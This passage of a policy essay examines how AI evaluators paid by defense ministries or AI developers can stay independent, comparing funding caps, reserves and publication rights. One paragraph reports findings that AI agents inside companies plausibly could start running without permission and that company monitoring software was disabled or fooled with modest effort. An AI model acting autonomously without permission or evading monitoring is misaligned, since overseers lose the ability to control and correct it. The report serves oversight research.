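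Screening at US defense research centers misses some influences, such as an analyst's wish to please the sponsor. Restrictions on moving between jobs could partly make up for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI developers, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. An evaluator could apply the same rule to people who move between it and the ministries it works for.

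This would exclude some of the few people who know both AI testing and military operations. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees of AI companies do narrow technical work while someone else leads the audit. That should work for former officers too, but it won't help with loyalty that develops during a five-year contract. An evaluator might reduce that loyalty by changing the lead tester every year or two, though each new tester would have to learn the client's systems.

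The Health Effects Institute lets its government and industry sponsors suggest research topics but does not let them review results before publication, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). An AI evaluator with the same rule could still drift toward the subjects its clients preferred, unless it set aside a fixed share of its budget for tests that no client had requested.

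Staff dissent and outside review have mostly exposed problems instead of preventing them. The outside review of the American Psychological Association came too late to change the policy it examined, but an evaluator can arrange a review before publishing. Brundage and colleagues mention a case in which METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A reviewer with a security clearance could do the same for a military test.

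Some of these safeguards kept an organization to its purpose but did not change what the client did. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused, and the Army kept most of its analysts after Johns Hopkins refused to fire their director. Such safeguards are enough for an organization that promised only to stay out of autonomous weapons, but not for one that promised to prevent accidents.

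### What AI evaluators promise now

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the AI developers whose models they test. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and won't take donations from employees of leading developers. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, generally charges a market rate because it believes evaluators deserve fair pay (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organizations for which it runs evaluations.

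FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges developers market rates where practical but limits them to at most 10 percent of its annual revenue, according to the consulting policy in its *We are committed to transparency*.

Refusing clients' money can limit an evaluator's growth. Barnes says fundraising constrains METR's hiring to some degree, because AI companies pay so well. But in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Few evaluators could expect to match that, and an organization that relies on donors has to consider what those donors want to hear.

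Evaluators need model access from developers as well as money. METR uses a large amount of free access. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings because they want access to the next model. A cap on income doesn't reduce that pressure, or an evaluator's need for a ministry's classified data.

Publication terms vary as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who need OpenAI's written approval before they publish findings about an unreleased model. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on publicly available versions. FAR.AI likewise accepts confidentiality agreements about unreleased models but won't sign anything that threatens its freedom to comment on public ones.

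These terms would protect an evaluator much less if the model were built only for an army. The public would never get the model, so the evaluator might never get the right to discuss it.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that run them. For the report, METR negotiated access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on terms better suited to secret work. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

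METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without permission, though they couldn't have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic also disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. These findings are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on companies for access and still criticize them. But the companies volunteered, so one that feared the results could have stayed out.

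#### Defense money

None of these groups sets a limit specifically for defense money in its published statements on funding and conflicts. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap applies to for-profit developers, not governments. FAR.AI also allows free consulting for governments, so a ministry could take up a lot of staff time without appearing in the revenue figures.

Apollo Research's ban on separate grants would apply to a ministry that hired it to run evaluations, but it wouldn't limit the size of the contract. Apollo's staff must step aside if they have a financial interest in the organization they are evaluating. If the ministry paid Apollo to test a developer's model, that rule would cover an employee's shares in the developer but not an employee's hope of a job at the ministry. This may soon matter, because in the winter of 2025–26 Apollo was recruiting someone to expand its "existing relationships"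 with the US Intelligence Community, though those relationships may not involve payment.

In January 2026, Apollo also announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with outside investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors independent of the company and its funders. These directors are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations, but since they hold at most a third of the seats, they would need other directors' votes to stop a contract.

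Epoch AI's *Our Funding* states that the research group has contracts with large AI labs and "major government offices", but gives no cap for either. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to it. In *What is Epoch*, the group admits that it disclosed the funding badly and that this access reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the test. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future tests and offer companies equal access. A ministry that paid for a private test could create the same problem if it shared the questions with its favorite supplier.

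METR's list of supporters includes Britain's AI Security Institute but no defense ministry. Outsiders can't use the list to rule out a defense donor, because it is incomplete and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects it sorts by sensitivity. Any of these groups could resolve the question by stating publicly whether it has defense donors.

Disclosure rules may be adopted before caps are. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and RAND, has published a standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. There is no obvious reason this would exclude dependence on a defense ministry.

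Caps on one client's share of revenue are harder to set. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator would need at least ten equal clients to keep each at 10 percent, or seven to keep each below 15. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. The problem is worse in defense, since most countries have only one defense ministry.

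### The $10 million evaluator again

The hypothetical evaluator described earlier gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from one defense contract and has $3.3 million in reserves. Reporting a fault in full raises its chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 percent. The table shows the effect of each safeguard on its own, with the evaluator's other income held at $4 million.

| | No safeguard | Twelve months' reserves | 20% cap | Right to publish |
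|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual value of the contract | $6 million | $6 million | $1 million | $3.6 million |
| Total annual budget | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million | $7.6 million |
| Expected annual loss from reporting in full | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $0.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Time until reserves run out if the client cancels | About 7 months | 20 months | 40 months | About 11 months |
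| A mild report pays if the chance of exposure is below | 45% | 45% | 7.5% | 27% |

Reserves give the evaluator time to find another funder, but they don't reduce how much money it loses by being honest. It also has to find another $6.7 million to build them, which would take nearly seven years if it saved a tenth of its budget every year.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, hoped to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. At that rate, about $460,000 per person per year, the evaluator could employ about 22 people and would have to do without two of them while it saved. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, so an organization that also had to pay for computing could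 probably afford fewer people.

The cap changes the incentives most, but it also costs the evaluator by far the most. With $4 million from other sources, the evaluator can accept only $1 million from the ministry, because anything more would exceed a fifth of its total budget. Its budget and staff both fall by half. The ministry's other $5 million of tests would go to someone else or not happen. To keep its $10 million budget under the cap, the evaluator would have to find another $4 million a year from other funders.

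A strict cap on defense income can also force an evaluator to give up a contract just after losing other funding. Suppose the evaluator has a $2 million defense contract within a $10 million budget. If donors withdraw $4 million, the contract rises from 20% of its income to a third, which could put it over the cap. A grace period of a year or two would be sensible, provided the evaluator publicly announced when it began.

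How much an evaluator gives up for a publication right depends on what the client refuses to share. The table shows the case where the ministry withdraws the 40 percent of its tests that use secret data. These may well be the most valuable tests, since they show how a system performs under realistic conditions. The evaluator then depends less on the ministry, but only because it has lost that work.

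Publishing helps mainly because other people can check the evaluator's reports. Suppose a mild report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed when only the ministry sees the details, and a 50 percent chance when outside researchers do. At 10 percent, a mild report would still be profitable for the evaluator. At 50 percent, it would cost the evaluator an expected $2 million in other income and save it an expected $1.1 million.

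But the evaluator may choose not to use its right to publish. A duty to publish a short summary of every test would be stronger, because the evaluator's managers would accept it before they knew the results. The ministry would also have less reason to see an unfavorable summary as hostile, since the evaluator would have to publish one whatever the result.

None of the three safeguards works well alone. This evaluator might sensibly combine a duty to publish summaries, eight or nine months' reserves, and a plan to reduce the ministry's share over several years. It would still be vulnerable while that share was falling, and its board should say so publicly.

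Different funding arrangements could reduce these costs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues also mention payments by insurers, pools run by regulators and levies on the industry, though they say there is little evidence about which works best. A legislature could put a small percentage of military AI spending into a testing fund that no purchasing office controlled. The defense minister might still persuade legislators to cut the fund.

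### Limits of the evidence

The table of ten safeguards draws on about a dozen organizations over more than 75 years, and few of them tested AI. Some are known because of scandal, as with the psychologists, and others, such as JASON, partly because they survived. Neither group would probably include an evaluator that quietly softened its reports for ten years, or one whose publication rights were so clear that no client ever tried to suppress anything. We can't tell whether these missing cases would make the safeguards look better or worse.

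Everyday pressure is probably less dramatic than these cases suggest. Social Science Space (2016) describes surveys of evaluators in Britain, the United States, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, attempts to influence the work came most often from the person who hired the evaluator. Requests ranged from changing the wording, often to make it more positive, to misinterpreting results. The surveys capture only pressure that evaluators noticed and were willing to report.

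Organizations with famous experts or other sources of money can demand better safeguards, but they would probably be harder to pressure even without them. This can make a useless safeguard look effective.

Suppose 100 evaluators have a strong bargaining position and 100 have a weak one. Eighty of the strong evaluators obtain a right to publish, but only 20 of the weak ones do. Ten percent of the strong evaluators drift and 40 percent of the weak ones do, whether or not they have the right. Among the 100 evaluators with a right to publish, 16 drift. Among the 100 without it, 34 do. A researcher who compared these two groups would conclude that the right to publish cut drift by more than half, even though it had no effect.

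The more useful comparisons are between cases that share a test or a client. Scale and the US center worked on the same test, so the subject is unlikely to explain the difference in what they could release. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had much the same client before and after 1962, when its scientists' findings became easier to identify, although the people and the weapons changed. Comparisons like these can't show how often a safeguard would work elsewhere.

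A defense ministry could produce much better evidence fairly cheaply. If it planned 40 small AI tests, it could randomly choose 20 in which the evaluator would publish a summary by default. A second team that didn't know which tests had been chosen could then compare each evaluator's raw results with its final report. Some tests would have to stay secret for good reasons, but the ministry could exclude those before making the random choice. Forty tests would be enough to reveal only a large effect.
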